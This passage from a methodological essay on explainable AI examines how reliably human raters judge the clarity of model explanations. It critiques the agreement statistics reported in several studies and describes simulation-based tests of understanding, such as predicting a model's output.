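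Atanasova and colleagues give an alpha of about 0.67 as the usual minimum but note that standards vary between fields. Chouman and colleagues cite a benchmark under which an intraclass correlation below 0.40 is poor. Except for the corneal reports, every study in the table that reports alpha, an intraclass correlation or kappa has low values.

### Majorities without agreement

Naagarajan and colleagues recruited four control engineers, a mathematician and two psychologists to rate 26 scenarios each. This should have produced 182 ratings, but the total was 155. Clarity, which the researchers defined as logical structure, averaged 3.43 out of 5. They describe its alpha of 0.26 as moderate, which overstates the agreement. The raters still agreed more on clarity than on any other quality, perhaps because judging a text's structure requires less knowledge of control engineering than judging its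 accuracy.

The researchers argue that experts can disagree about how good an explanation is while agreeing about which of two is better. In direct comparisons, experts preferred the researchers' method to LIME and SHAP, two widely used feature attribution methods, in 62% to 71% of choices. This is reasonable evidence that the method is better on average, but it doesn't show that the experts agreed with one another. If every expert prefers a method 68% of the time, regardless of the scenario, two experts will make the same choice only 56% of the time (0.68² + 0.32²), compared with 50% if they choose at random. The experts chose the explanation that better identified the root cause, better accounted for the timing of the action, or would better support decisions in a control room, so none of the comparisons was about clarity.

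The pattern was similar in the fact-checking study, where three annotators ranked the justifications for each claim, with ties allowed. Alpha was 0.32 for overall quality, 0.26 for coverage of the important points, 0.18 for lack of redundancy and −0.10 for lack of contradiction. Yet each annotator, on average, ranked the human-written summary first for overall quality, though they split two to one over which of the two automatic methods came second. Averages can therefore show a large difference between kinds of explanation even when raters disagree about individual cases, but they are much less reliable for small differences.

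Part of the disagreement came from the way people used the ranks. One annotator's average ranks for lack of contradiction were 1.03, 1.13 and 1.18, so this person nearly always tied all three for first place. Another annotator gave the human-written summary an average rank of 2.18, the worst of the three. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that ties and differences of a single rank may have lowered alpha, but they also take seriously the possibility that the task is too difficult for people. They note that comparable studies of machine-written summaries and answers had not reported agreement, so nobody could tell whether those studies had the same problem.

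A second task in the same study shows that raters can agree more about explanations that are less helpful. Pairs of annotators read a justification and judged whether the claim was true, false, or impossible to determine from the information given. They agreed least on the human-written summaries, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.27, and most on the sentences picked by a model trained only to imitate those summaries, with 0.40. But both annotators reached the correct verdict for 40% of the human-written summaries, compared with 24% of the model's selections. Much of the extra agreement came from pairs who both judged that the model's selections contained too little information, which happened in 25% of cases.

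Yao and colleagues found the lowest agreement. Two experts rated the overall quality of 21 analyses on a seven-point scale, and the intraclass correlation was −0.15 for one rating and −0.36 for the average of the two. For methodological quality, the values were 0.02 and 0.03. Pairs of non-experts agreed a little more, with 0.11 for quality, a composite that included clarity, and 0.45 for how risky the analysis seemed.

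The two experts' scores for overall quality were 0.67 points apart on average on a seven-point scale. The study tested whether giving the agents a package of research skills improved their work, and analyses produced with the package scored only 0.39 points higher than those produced without it, a smaller difference than the one between the experts. Yao and colleagues therefore treat the scores as noisy descriptions rather than stable measurements of quality. With 21 items and two raters, the coefficients are also imprecise, so −0.15 is best read as "no detectable agreement" and not as evidence that the experts had opposite standards.

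### Within one point of each other

Chouman and colleagues asked nine people with different levels of expertise to rate seven qualities on five-point scales. The quality closest to clarity is comprehensibility, which they define as whether the explanation is easy to understand. Averaged over all seven qualities, the intraclass correlation for one rater was 0.066 for the face network and 0.060 for the picture classifier. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.021 and −0.009, respectively.

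The researchers nevertheless conclude that agreement was strong in practice, because two raters scored the same answer within one point of each other 78.4% of the time for the face network and 75.9% of the time for the classifier. They argue that the difference between a 4 and a 5 is minor.

These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement. Two people who ignored the answers and picked 3, 4 or 5 at random would be within one point of each other 78% of the time, because only two of the nine equally likely combinations (3 with 5, and 5 with 3) are more than one point apart. They would give identical ratings 33% of the time, and their average rating would be 4.0. The real raters gave identical ratings 32.1% of the time for both networks, and their averages were 4.01 and 4.05.

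The comparison would be unfair if the raters had used the whole scale, because two people who pick at random from 1 to 5 are within one point only 52% of the time, which would make 76% to 78% impressive. Chouman and colleagues publish averages and box plots, not a count of each score, but the averages are all high, ranging from 3.50 to 4.48 across all qualities and expertise groups.

The Fleiss' kappa values, −0.022 and −0.009, allow a more direct check, because kappa depends on how often the raters used each score. Solving the formula for *e* with these values and the 32.1% of identical ratings gives a chance level of about 34% for the face network and 33% for the classifier. People who spread their ratings over roughly three scores would be expected to agree by chance about that often. They need not have used 3, 4 and 5 equally. If 5% of ratings were 2s, 20% were 3s, 45% were 4s and 30%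 were 5s, the average would again be 4.0, and two unrelated ratings would be within one point of each other about 80% of the time.

The nine raters did not necessarily answer at random. They may have read every answer carefully but applied different standards, or the answers may have been so similar in quality that the ratings reflected only personal taste. But ratings within one point of each other are not evidence of agreement here, because two ratings of different answers would have been about as close. Krippendorff's alpha for ordinal ratings counts small differences as small disagreements, and it was still close to zero.

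Experts gave systematically lower ratings than beginners, which Chouman and colleagues also offer as a reason for the low coefficients, but the difference is too small to account for the disagreement. When raters judged how comprehensible the answers about the face network were, pairs of raters were one point apart 48% of the time and further apart 19% of the time, so the average squared gap was at least 1.2. The group averages were 4.08 for beginners, 4.19 for intermediates and 3.75 for experts. Assuming three raters in each group, these differences contribute about 0.08 to the squared gap, or 6% of it. For the picture classifier, where the groups were further apart, the share is about 16%. Removing the group differences would leave the intraclass correlations at roughly 0.05 and 0.04.

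Some raters within each group may also have been more generous than others. A version of the intraclass correlation that ignores each rater's average would show whether they put the answers in a similar order. The researchers cite Kendall's W as evidence of agreement on order, but they used it to compare rankings of the seven qualities, not of the answers. Its values were 0.260 for the face network and 0.083 for the classifier. Nine people with unrelated rankings would average 0.11, so the value for the classifier is no better than chance. The researchers also claim that all groups rated coherence and specificity highest, but beginners gave the answers about the classifier their highest average marks for comprehensibility and correctness.

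### The high results

The corneal reports have by far the highest agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 between two senior specialists. Wang and Wang and Qin both report this kappa and the same average ratings: 4.8 for logical clarity, 4.7 for how traceable the reasoning was, and 4.8 for clinical usefulness. The standard deviations, the system's accuracy, and its running time of 95 ± 12 seconds are also identical.

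It is unclear whether the two papers describe the same study. Each has 20 eyes from 20 patients, and their ratings match to the decimal on every quality, which would be unlikely if the raters had read different texts. But Wang (2025) accepted eyes that had already had refractive surgery and used reports from DeepSeek and GPT-4.0, whereas Wang and Qin (2026) excluded patients with earlier corneal surgery and used reports from DeepSeek and GPT-5.3. Wang and Qin cite the earlier paper but do not say whether the data are shared. Until they do, the two papers should count as one result at most.

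The kappa of 0.92 may not measure agreement about clarity. Both papers present it as agreement on the ratings of the reports, but the discussion of limitations in Wang and Qin describes it as agreement on the diagnoses. It also can't be agreement on clarity alone, at least if it is an ordinary kappa and the ratings are whole numbers. With 20 reports and an average rating of 4.8, perfect agreement would give a kappa of 1, and a single disagreement would lower it to about 0.86 or less. The 0.92 could come from pooling all the rated qualities, or from the diagnoses.

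Even if the figure does describe the ratings, these two specialists were unusually likely to agree. They had already diagnosed the same 20 eyes to provide the ground truth for testing the system, and had discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. They therefore shared a view of what each report should conclude before rating it. The system matched their agreed diagnoses about 93% of the time, so most reports were consistent with what they already believed. Wang and Qin acknowledge that this could have biased the ratings and recommend independent reviewers.

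Lamb had a better design for measuring agreement, in which 15 reviewers, most of them health professionals, all rated the same ten rewritten notes. The average clarity rating was 4.53 out of 5. Gwet's AC2 was between 0.62 and 0.71 for the five rated qualities, but the intraclass correlations were low. Lamb attributes the low correlations to restricted range, since all ten texts got good ratings, and prefers Gwet's coefficients because they remain high when most ratings are the same.

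The reviewers' yes-or-no judgements on safety show how much the choice of coefficient matters. They judged the text safe in 87.3% of evaluations, and pairs of reviewers agreed 78.1% of the time. Gwet's AC1 is 0.72, which Lamb calls substantial. But reviewers who answered at random, saying "safe" 87.3% of the time, would agree 77.9% of the time (0.873² + 0.127²). Fleiss' kappa, calculated from the same figures, is about 0.01. Like raters A and B, the reviewers agreed that the texts were mostly safe, but hardly agreed on which ones were not. Nine of the ten texts received at least one warning, but none received warnings from more than five of the 15 reviewers.

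Much the same seems to be true of clarity. The published average, the standard deviation of 0.77 and the 91.3% share of 4s and 5s imply that about two-thirds of the ratings were 5s and a quarter were 4s. Reviewers who drew their ratings at random from that mix would reach an AC2 of about 0.7, close to the top of the range that Lamb reports. The high coefficient therefore confirms that reviewers generally found the texts clear, as the average already showed, but it is not evidence that they could agree on which texts were clearer.

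A plausible reason for this is that the texts varied little in clarity, since all ten came from one app designed to write plainly. The reviewers also had the original notes, which were full of the abbreviations and technical terms the app was meant to remove, but they rated only the rewritten versions. Rating both for clarity would have widened the range and shown whether the reviewers agree when the texts differ more.

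## Why do experts and non-experts judge explanations differently?

The experts recruited by Chouman and colleagues found answers about neural networks less comprehensible than beginners did, which might suggest that experts are simply harder to please. But two people can rate the same explanation differently for at least four reasons:

- **Strictness:** one rater gives lower marks to everything.
- **Criteria:** the raters want different things from an explanation, such as brevity or completeness.
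- **Knowledge:** one rater can read a term or chart that means nothing to the other.
- **Wording:** the question is vague, so the raters answer different questions. "Is this explanation clear?" could mean clear to the rater or clear to the bank's customers.

Strictness is the least serious of these, because a researcher can correct for it with arithmetic. Suppose two loan applicants and an engineer rate four explanations of the same rejection:

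| Explanation | Lenient applicant | Strict applicant | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that would lead to approval | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| One-sentence reason | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Table of attribution scores | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Diagram of the whole model | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Average | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The two applicants never give an explanation the same rating, but they rank the explanations in the same order. If the researcher subtracts each person's average from their ratings, the applicants agree perfectly. The engineer values completeness and ranks the explanations in the opposite order, so subtracting averages doesn't remove the engineer's disagreement with the applicants.

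The engineer and the lenient applicant give the same average rating, which hides their disagreement. If the researcher pools their ratings, all four explanations score 3.5 and look equally clear. A difference in average ratings between experts and non-experts is therefore weak evidence of whether they would choose the same explanation.

### What experts and users want

In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared what 35 XAI experts, mostly researchers, and 32 crowd workers with investing experience value in explanations. Both groups rated the importance of 12 qualities on a five-point scale, separately for each purpose an explanation might serve, such as supporting a decision or auditing a model. The crowd workers imagined using an AI investment adviser, while each expert considered one of five applications.

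Experts and users differed significantly in their criteria, or which qualities they rated highly (p = 0.002), but not in their strictness, or how high their ratings were overall (p = 0.511). Both groups ranked faithfulness first and gave high ratings to openness about the model's uncertainty and the explanation's own limits. Comprehensibility averaged 3.89 among experts and 4.05 among users.

The largest disagreement was about personalisation, meaning that the explanation suits the reader's needs and preferences. Experts rated it 3.14 and users almost 3.9. Experts rated compactness higher than users did, at 3.45 compared with 2.98. So an expert who marks down a long explanation on behalf of users may be applying a preference that the users don't share.

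Experts and non-experts gave almost identical overall ratings to the importance of interactivity, the ability to answer follow-up questions, with averages of 3.92 and 3.91. But the experts' average includes a rating of 3.33 for improving a model, a purpose the non-experts did not rate. Across the five purposes that both groups rated, the experts' average was higher, at 4.03. The gap was widest for decision support (4.29 for experts against 3.81 for non-experts) and for adjusting how a system behaves (4.31 against 3.97).

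Liao and colleagues suggest that the groups may have understood some of these qualities differently. Experts may picture a user asking questions until the cause is clear, while users would rather the system gave the right level of detail from the start. If so, part of the disagreement is about wording. The survey asked people what they value in explanations in general, and they might choose differently when shown real ones.

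### What difference does knowledge make?

Knowledge can raise or lower ratings. An engineer may find a chart clear because they have seen hundreds like it, or unclear because they notice that the axis has no label.

In *AIDE*, Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024) tested a method that explains a prediction by showing the training examples that influenced it most. They asked 33 volunteers whether the explanations of three predictions were "clear and easy to comprehend". The half with more knowledge of machine learning agreed in 41 of 48 answers (85%), and the other half in 40 of 51 (78%). This is the reverse of what Chouman and colleagues found, but agreement did not rise steadily with knowledge. Beginners agreed in 14 of 15 answers, intermediates in 26 of 36, advanced participants in 34 of 39 and experts in 7 of 9. With only five beginners and three experts, the sample is too small to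 support a general rule about which group is stricter.

Experts and non-experts can also make the same mistake for different reasons. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) compared how people with and without a background in AI perceived three robots that explained their actions. One gave reasons in ordinary language, one used ordinary language without reasons, and one recited numbers from its own calculations. Both groups trusted the numbers more than they should have. *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) reports that the people with an AI background assumed they could use the numbers later, even though they couldn't understand them at the time. The other group relied on a different rule of thumb. Agreement between experts and non-experts therefore doesn't guarantee that either group has understood an explanation.

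In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people XAI charts with and without a written explanation by a language model. The explanations raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and those with the least experience of XAI gained most. Their larger gain would make sense if the charts required knowledge they lacked, but the experiment measured only how well people felt they understood.

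Experts in the same field can also differ. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) studied ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, five in emergency medicine and five in infectious diseases. The clinicians rated explanations of a model that predicted whether COVID-19 patients needed a hospital bed. They used a six-point scale to rate whether each explanation was intuitively understandable and whether it helped them make a decision (actionability). Each case went to a pair of clinicians with similar experience, one from each specialty.

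For each case, the clinicians saw SHAP attribution scores, a small decision tree and a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of how the variables affect one another's probabilities. No pair of clinicians reached a weighted kappa of 0.4, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses, for any of the three. Infectious-disease specialists chose SHAP as the best explanation for the case 72% of the time, and emergency clinicians chose it 44% of the time. The emergency clinicians chose the tree in another 36% of cases, and one of them liked it because it resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency staff use.

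Understandability and actionability generally rose together, but the correlation was only 0.17 in the emergency clinicians' ratings of the tree. These clinicians could evidently find a tree easy to follow without finding it useful.

The study can't show how much of the disagreement came from specialty. Every pair combined the two specialties, so we can't tell whether two emergency clinicians would have agreed more closely. The researchers report a significant difference between the specialties in how understandable they found the Bayesian network (p < 0.001). But with five people in each specialty, the exact version of their test can't give a p-value below 0.008 if each person counts once. They must have counted every rating separately, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

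### Developers writing for patients

Researchers often ask specialists to judge whether an explanation would be clear to someone else. An experiment in *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (Nahar, Abba Omar et al., 2025) gives reason to doubt that specialists can judge this. It involved 194 students on a graduate course in software engineering and machine learning. Counting internships and research, 63% had worked as data scientists and 51% as software engineers.

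The participants wrote explanations for an imaginary device that screens people with diabetes for retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness. The device grades the disease from 0 to 4 using an image of the eye and the patient's age and gender. Each participant spent about eight hours writing a general explanation of the device and an explanation of an individual diagnosis. Their course had covered explanation techniques and the needs of different audiences, but not the disease or how to talk to patients.

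All participants had to follow a policy that required accessible explanations. In the first experiment, 124 participants each received one of six versions of the policy at random. Half of the versions were one sentence asking for explanations that were "clear, timely, and accessible". The other half added a detailed list of requirements, including an eighth-grade reading level, about that of a 13-year-old, for untrained users. Some versions said the purpose was to preserve people's dignity, some said it was to help people work with the AI, and the rest stated no purpose. Participants assessed their own compliance, which did not affect their course grade.

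In the second experiment, 70 participants from another semester all received the detailed list without the opening sentence, and compliance counted towards their grade. The researchers told them to write the general explanation for nurses and volunteers and the individual one for patients. Participants in the first experiment had chosen their own audiences, so the researchers analysed quality only where those participants had chosen the same audiences.

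The researchers graded the work with a codebook, a set of written rules for assigning labels. They checked for nine policy requirements and four common failures. For part of the grading, they had a language model repeat the labeling, re-examined every disagreement, and corrected 92 of 868 labels. Where language models proved unreliable, two people graded 40 explanations independently, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was between 0.83 and 1. The researchers measured reading level with a standard formula based on word and sentence length.

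No explanation fully complied with the policy, and the policy's wording and purpose made little difference. Grading for compliance improved it on most requirements but not on plain language, and only four individual explanations met the reading level. The researchers judged that 88% of participants' solutions would be impossible to understand without expertise in machine learning, often because they used terms such as "confusion matrix" (a table of a model's right and wrong answers). Almost half of the individual explanations highlighted parts of the eye image without saying what the highlighting meant, and 22% used unexplained medical terms such as "neovascularization" (the growth of new blood vessels).

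The participants were poor judges of their own work. In the first experiment, they often claimed to have complied when they obviously had not. Many admitted that they didn't know how to write accessibly, but they rarely mentioned the difficulty of knowing what a patient would want explained. Specialists who overlook missing content in what they write for patients will probably also overlook it when they rate clarity on patients' behalf. This is an inference, since nobody asked the participants to rate other people's explanations.

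The grading has a similar weakness, because the researchers, who specialise in computing and sociology, judged clarity on behalf of patients and nurses, none of whom read the explanations. The researchers had interviewed clinicians and patients and attended diabetes conferences, so they were better prepared than the participants, but they concede that they may be more critical than ordinary users. The high kappas show that two people applied the codebook in the same way, but patients might be confused by different things.

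Even the study's own criteria conflict. Nahar and colleagues quote a summary as an example of good writing for patients. It begins "Your eye scan shows proliferative diabetic retinopathy, a serious condition", then explains what this means and recommends urgent care. Its three sentences score at about an eleventh-grade level on the usual readability formula, well above the policy's limit, partly because the disease's name is so long.

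Readers also have trouble recognising which audience a text is for. In *Mind the Prompt* (2026), a language model adapted explanations of automated plans to different audiences, and participants guessed the intended one. They identified explanations for non-experts only 36.7% of the time in a construction scenario and 23.3% in an agricultural one. This may be partly due to the explanations themselves, since the underlying plans contained terms such as "Pareto optimality". But researchers should not assume that a text suits lay readers if people can't recognise that it is meant for them.

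### Lawyers reading credit explanations

Whether someone counts as an expert depends on the subject. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) consulted legal experts on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. These experts knew what the law requires of automated decisions but were not machine-learning specialists. Nine completed a questionnaire in which they took the role of a bank's legal adviser and assessed explanations of rejected loan applications. Six gave interviews.

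They generally found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. One said that "as a user, I would need additional training" to interpret a chart of the whole model. Another complained in an interview that the explanations were unclear "even [to] me, who has read a paper or two". Several suggested adding plain text or using it instead.

Opinions differed most on a method that gives one rule for the rejection and another for how to gain approval. One expert called it "hardly helpful" and another "fairly intelligible". Only four of the nine experts had seen this method, but their answers on how well they understood the decision ranged from "not at all" to "very well". The surveys treat rules much like these as naturally readable, so a familiar format evidently doesn't guarantee that readers will agree.

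The lawyers also applied their own criterion, whether a customer could use the explanation to contest the decision. One pointed out that customers "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation", because they would at least know where to inquire further. Another thought that a counterfactual would please customers by showing them how to improve their chances, but would not help anyone assess the risk of discrimination. A lawyer's high rating could therefore reflect an explanation's legal usefulness more than its clarity.

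Like the developers, the lawyers were partly judging for others. They thought the average bank customer would struggle, but no customers took part to confirm this. The lawyers' reports of their own difficulty are stronger evidence, because they didn't have to guess how someone else would respond.

### Does training raters help?

Training raters to work from shared rules often reduces this disagreement. The two evaluators who used the seven-level scorecard agreed more often after they discussed their grades, and one group of raters in another study reached a kappa of 0.71 after a one-hour workshop. But training does not always work. The clinicians in Pavia all watched the same video on how to read the explanations and still disagreed.

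Training raters works best for reducing disagreements caused by vague wording and differences in strictness, and removing these disagreements discards no information about clarity. Raters who know that "clear" means "clear to a patient with no medical training", and who have seen examples of explanations scored 2 and 4, are at least answering the same question on the same scale.

The benefit of teaching criteria is more doubtful. If a trainer teaches the applicant and the engineer that brevity matters more than completeness, their ratings will converge, but only because the trainer chose a side. Both will still need the same things from an explanation as before. Liao and colleagues avoided this by teaching their crowd workers what each criterion meant without telling them how important it was, and the workers' priorities still differed from the experts'.

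Training that gives lay raters new knowledge can defeat its own purpose. These raters are useful because they don't know what a SHAP value is, and once a trainer has explained it, they can no longer show how an untrained borrower would react to the bank's letter. Showing raters the video in Pavia was reasonable if the hospital planned to show it to everyone who would use the system. Otherwise, the ratings came from people who were better prepared than the real users.

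Researchers can also split the question into yes/no criteria. Take the letter "We rejected your application because your utilisation ratio is 0.9." Three criteria might be:

- Does it give a single reason? Yes.
- Is it shorter than 20 words? Yes.
- Does it avoid unexplained technical terms? No.

The engineer and the applicant could agree on every answer and still disagree about whether the letter is clear. If each criterion counts equally, the letter gets two marks out of three, but an applicant who doesn't know what a utilisation ratio is has learned almost nothing from it. An agreement coefficient calculated from their ratings can't detect this disagreement, because it is about which criteria to use and how much weight to give each. Raters also still disagree on some answers, because what counts as an unexplained technical term depends on the reader. For example, a nurse might not notice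 that "retina" is a technical term, and an engineer might overlook "ratio" in the same way.

Such checklists are still useful because they show why an explanation scored badly and which part to rewrite. But high agreement among trained raters shows only that they have learned the same definition of clarity. To find out whether that definition is a good one, researchers need to test whether untrained readers from the intended audience understand high-scoring explanations better than low-scoring ones.

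## How can clarity be tested by what readers can do?

Researchers can test people's understanding of an explanation instead of asking them whether it is clear. For example, they can ask people what the model would decide about another applicant and check the answers against the model's output. That way, nobody has to agree on what "clear" means.

### Predicting what the model will do

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, described two tests of this kind. In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output for a given input. With the loan model, a test could go like this:

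1. The participant studies several past applicants, the model's decision about each, and an explanation of each decision. One applicant had a low income, little debt and fifteen years in the same job. The explanation of the rejection is a set of attribution scores, in which income counts most heavily against the applicant.
2. The researcher removes the explanations and describes a new applicant with a low income, little debt and thirty years in the same job.
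3. The participant predicts "approve" or "reject".
4. The researcher compares the prediction with the model's decision, which is "reject". Whether this applicant would have repaid the loan makes no difference.

In counterfactual simulation, participants predict what a model would do if a case they have already seen were changed. For example, the researcher shows them a loan applicant with fifteen years in the job, the model's rejection and its explanation, then asks what the model would do if one detail were different. The model would approve the loan if the applicant had a high income, but would still reject it if the applicant had only two years in the job. In the original version by Doshi-Velez and Kim, people had to name a change that would produce a desired output. Predictions are easier to score than named changes, because several different changes would often lead to approval.

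### Other tasks

Researchers have also used tasks that don't involve predicting an output.

| Task | Question about the loan model | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Rejection takes precedence over approval. Does "approve" fit the rules for someone with a low income and a long employment record? | No |
| Finding the features that matter | Which feature led to this applicant's rejection? | Income |
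| Editing | How would you change this application so that the model approves it? | Raise the income |
| Stating the rule | How does long employment affect the decision for someone with a low income? | It makes no difference |

Researchers usually score answers about features by precision (how many of the chosen features are right) and recall (how many of the right features the reader chose). Deciding which features are right is difficult. If researchers use the explanation as the answer key, the task mostly tests whether people can copy from it. Readers of a short counterfactual that mentions only income would also lose marks for ticking debt, even though debt matters to the model in other cases. Researchers can avoid both problems by building an artificial dataset in which they know what drives the model.

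Readers give the most direct evidence that they understand a rule when they state it themselves. But someone has to judge whether an answer like "they mostly care about your salary" is close enough, which brings back the problem of disagreement between raters.

Verification tasks score readers' answers against the explanation, while prediction tests score them against what the model does. Someone who perfectly understood the bank's letter, which falsely blamed short employment, would still make wrong predictions. A poor prediction score can therefore mean that the explanation was unclear or unfaithful. Verification isolates clarity better, but readers can pass it without learning anything true about the model.

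### Four rules for a fair test

A prediction score is hard to interpret unless the test rules out other ways of getting the answers right. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) sets out four precautions and was the first to combine them.

**Tests should use cases other than the ones explained.** If a bank printed its explanations in green for approvals and red for rejections, anyone could name the decision without reading a word. Real explanations reveal the decision in less obvious ways, for example by including the model's estimated probability of approval. In counterfactual simulation, people can keep the explanation in view while they predict the decision for a changed case, because the explanation belongs to the original case.

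**A comparison group that sees no explanations helps show how much the explanations add.** Readers of the attribution scores might predict 75% of decisions correctly, while people who studied the same applicants and decisions without explanations might reach 72% by spotting the pattern themselves. The explanations would then have added only three percentage points. The comparison is safest with different people in each group, because people who take the test first without explanations and then with them may improve partly through practice.

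**The test should include equal numbers of cases the model gets right and wrong.** Suppose a model correctly predicts whether someone will repay a loan 90% of the time. A participant who judges every borrower correctly, but knows nothing about the model, will match its answers in 90% of cases. If the model is wrong in half of the test cases, that participant's score falls to 50%. The researcher should also include equal numbers of approvals and rejections, or a participant could do well by always giving the more common answer.

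A test of clarity should require participants to answer every question, because letting them skip some can favor narrow explanations. For example, an explanation might give a rule that covers only five of 100 test applicants. Participants who can skip the rest may get all five right and score 100%, beating a broader explanation that leads to 80 correct answers out of 100. If they have to guess the other 95, with a 50% chance of being right on each, their expected score drops to 52.5%.

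Forced answers hide some misunderstandings. The three loan rules don't cover an applicant with a good income, little debt and two years in the job. A careful reader would notice the gap and guess. Another might wrongly believe the rules settle the matter and give the same answer. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, found that people over-interpret explanations in this way even when the explanations are easy to understand. Asking how confident people are in each answer, as the Dagstuhl report recommends, helps tell the two readers apart.

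### Length, new concepts and repeated terms

Researchers who write the explanations themselves can change one property at a time and know what each explanation implies. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, did this with rules about imaginary aliens. Participants saw an alien's circumstances, a set of rules about its tastes and a recommended meal, and judged whether the meal fitted the rules. Another version used symptoms and medicines. Participants could not rely on prior knowledge of what aliens eat. Half of the recommendations fitted the rules, so always answering yes would have done no better than chance.

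The researchers varied the number of lines, the number of terms in each rule's output, how often the input conditions appeared, and the number of new concepts. A new concept is a name for a combination of conditions. In the loan example, the bank could define a "risky borrower" as someone with a low income or high debt, and add the rule "reject risky borrowers". Or it could leave the concept implicit and write "reject anyone with a low income or high debt".

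In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) ran a larger version with three tasks: verification, forward simulation and counterfactual questions. The table gives the estimated effect of each change on response time, in seconds, for people who answered correctly.

| Change | Narayanan and colleagues: recipes | Narayanan and colleagues: medicines | Lage and colleagues: recipes | Lage and colleagues: medicines |
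|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 | +3.3 | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| One more output term | +1.3 | +1.7 | +1.6 | +2.4 |
| One more new concept | +8.4 | +4.6 | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| Leaving concepts implicit | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | +2.4 | +2.1 | +0.9 | +1.9 |

Each new concept slowed people down more than an extra line did, while repetition had a small effect that was not statistically significant in the later study. People were faster when the concepts were implicit, although both teams had expected named concepts to save time. This is probably because a reader who meets "risky borrower" has to find the definition on another line. The size of the effects is less certain than their direction. An extra line added over three seconds in one study and about one second in the other, even though the materials were very similar.

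Changes that slowed people down mostly also made them less satisfied. On the ten-point scale that Narayanan and colleagues used, each extra line lowered satisfaction by 0.17 to 0.19 points and each repetition by 0.15 to 0.18. An extra concept lowered it by 0.21 for recipes but hardly at all for medicines. In the later study, each new concept added about 0.2 points to difficulty ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. Lage and colleagues point out that their participants may have disliked questions that took longer because they earned less per hour on them.

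Accuracy hardly changed. Narayanan and colleagues found that it declined slightly as explanations got longer, most clearly for medicines, and Lage and colleagues found no significant effect of any change to the explanation. These results don't show that complexity is harmless, because the researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people could compensate for a harder explanation by taking longer. The researchers also excluded everyone who failed the practice questions, which left 452 of 600 people in the earlier study and 367 of 900 in the later one. Those excluded probably included the people most likely to answer incorrectly when given long explanations.

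The type of question had a clearer effect on accuracy. In five of the six experiments by Lage and colleagues, people got significantly fewer counterfactual questions right than simulation questions, and in five they took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer them. The same explanation could therefore seem clear or unclear depending on the type of question asked.

### Two features or eight

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested how well people understood a model that predicted apartment prices in New York. The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Across four experiments with 3,800 participants, some people saw a version with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one with eight. Some could see the weights and others could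 not. The versions gave the same prediction for almost every apartment, so any difference in participants' behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and estimated the real price. People who saw two features with their weights guessed most accurately. They only had to add $350,000 per bathroom, $1,000 per square foot and a constant. People who saw eight features with their weights guessed least accurately, worse than those who saw no weights. Showing people how a model works evidently helps them predict its output only if they can manage the calculation.

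The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced this apartment by adding the full amount for every bathroom. People who could see the weights corrected the price less than people who couldn't, even though the weights could have helped them notice the error. A second experiment with lower prices produced the same result.

The difference disappeared in a third experiment, in which people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. It returned in a fourth, but not among participants warned that the apartment had an unusual layout. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights had distracted people from the apartment. They also suspected that guessing the model's prediction had drawn people's own estimates towards it, in which case a simulation test can change the behaviour researchers measure afterwards. Guessing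 can't be the whole explanation, because the fourth experiment left out the guessing question and the difference still appeared.

These results show that predicting a model's output and catching the model's mistakes are separate skills. A bank that wants its loan officers to overrule bad decisions should test whether an explanation helps them do that, since a high simulation score doesn't guarantee it.

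### Heatmaps of animals and leaves

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested six feature attribution methods that explain image models with heatmaps. They recruited 1,150 people and analysed data from 723 who passed their checks. Each person went through three rounds, studying five images with the model's predictions and then predicting its output for seven new images without explanations. The researchers scored each method by its utility:

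utility = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without explanations

A utility of 1 means that the explanations made no difference. The researchers calculated utility for each round and combined the results. They showed one group heatmaps unrelated to the model, to check whether any colourful picture would make people pay more attention. These heatmaps gave no clear benefit in any of the three scenarios, with utilities from 0.94 to 1.02.

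In one scenario, a model that was supposed to distinguish huskies from wolves relied on the background, such as snow or grass. All six explanation methods had utilities above 1, and three were significantly better than no explanation. Grad-CAM had the highest utility, at 1.34. By the last round, people trained with it predicted 84% of the model's outputs correctly, compared with 63% for people trained without explanations.

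The benefit was smaller when the model sorted leaves into two plant families. People trained without explanations already reached 79% by the last round, and the best methods had a utility of only 1.13. The ranking also changed, with the Saliency method joint last for huskies and wolves but joint first for leaves.

No method helped with two species of fox that the model often confused, where utilities ranged from 0.90 to 1.00. Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show which part of an image the model uses, but not which feature of that part it responds to. For example, a highlighted patch of snow shows that the model relies on the background, but a highlighted ear doesn't show whether the model responds to its length, shape or colour. They also found that methods were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike, which supports this idea. The idea is plausible,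 but there were only three sets of images, and some other difference between them could be responsible.

### Editing hotel reviews

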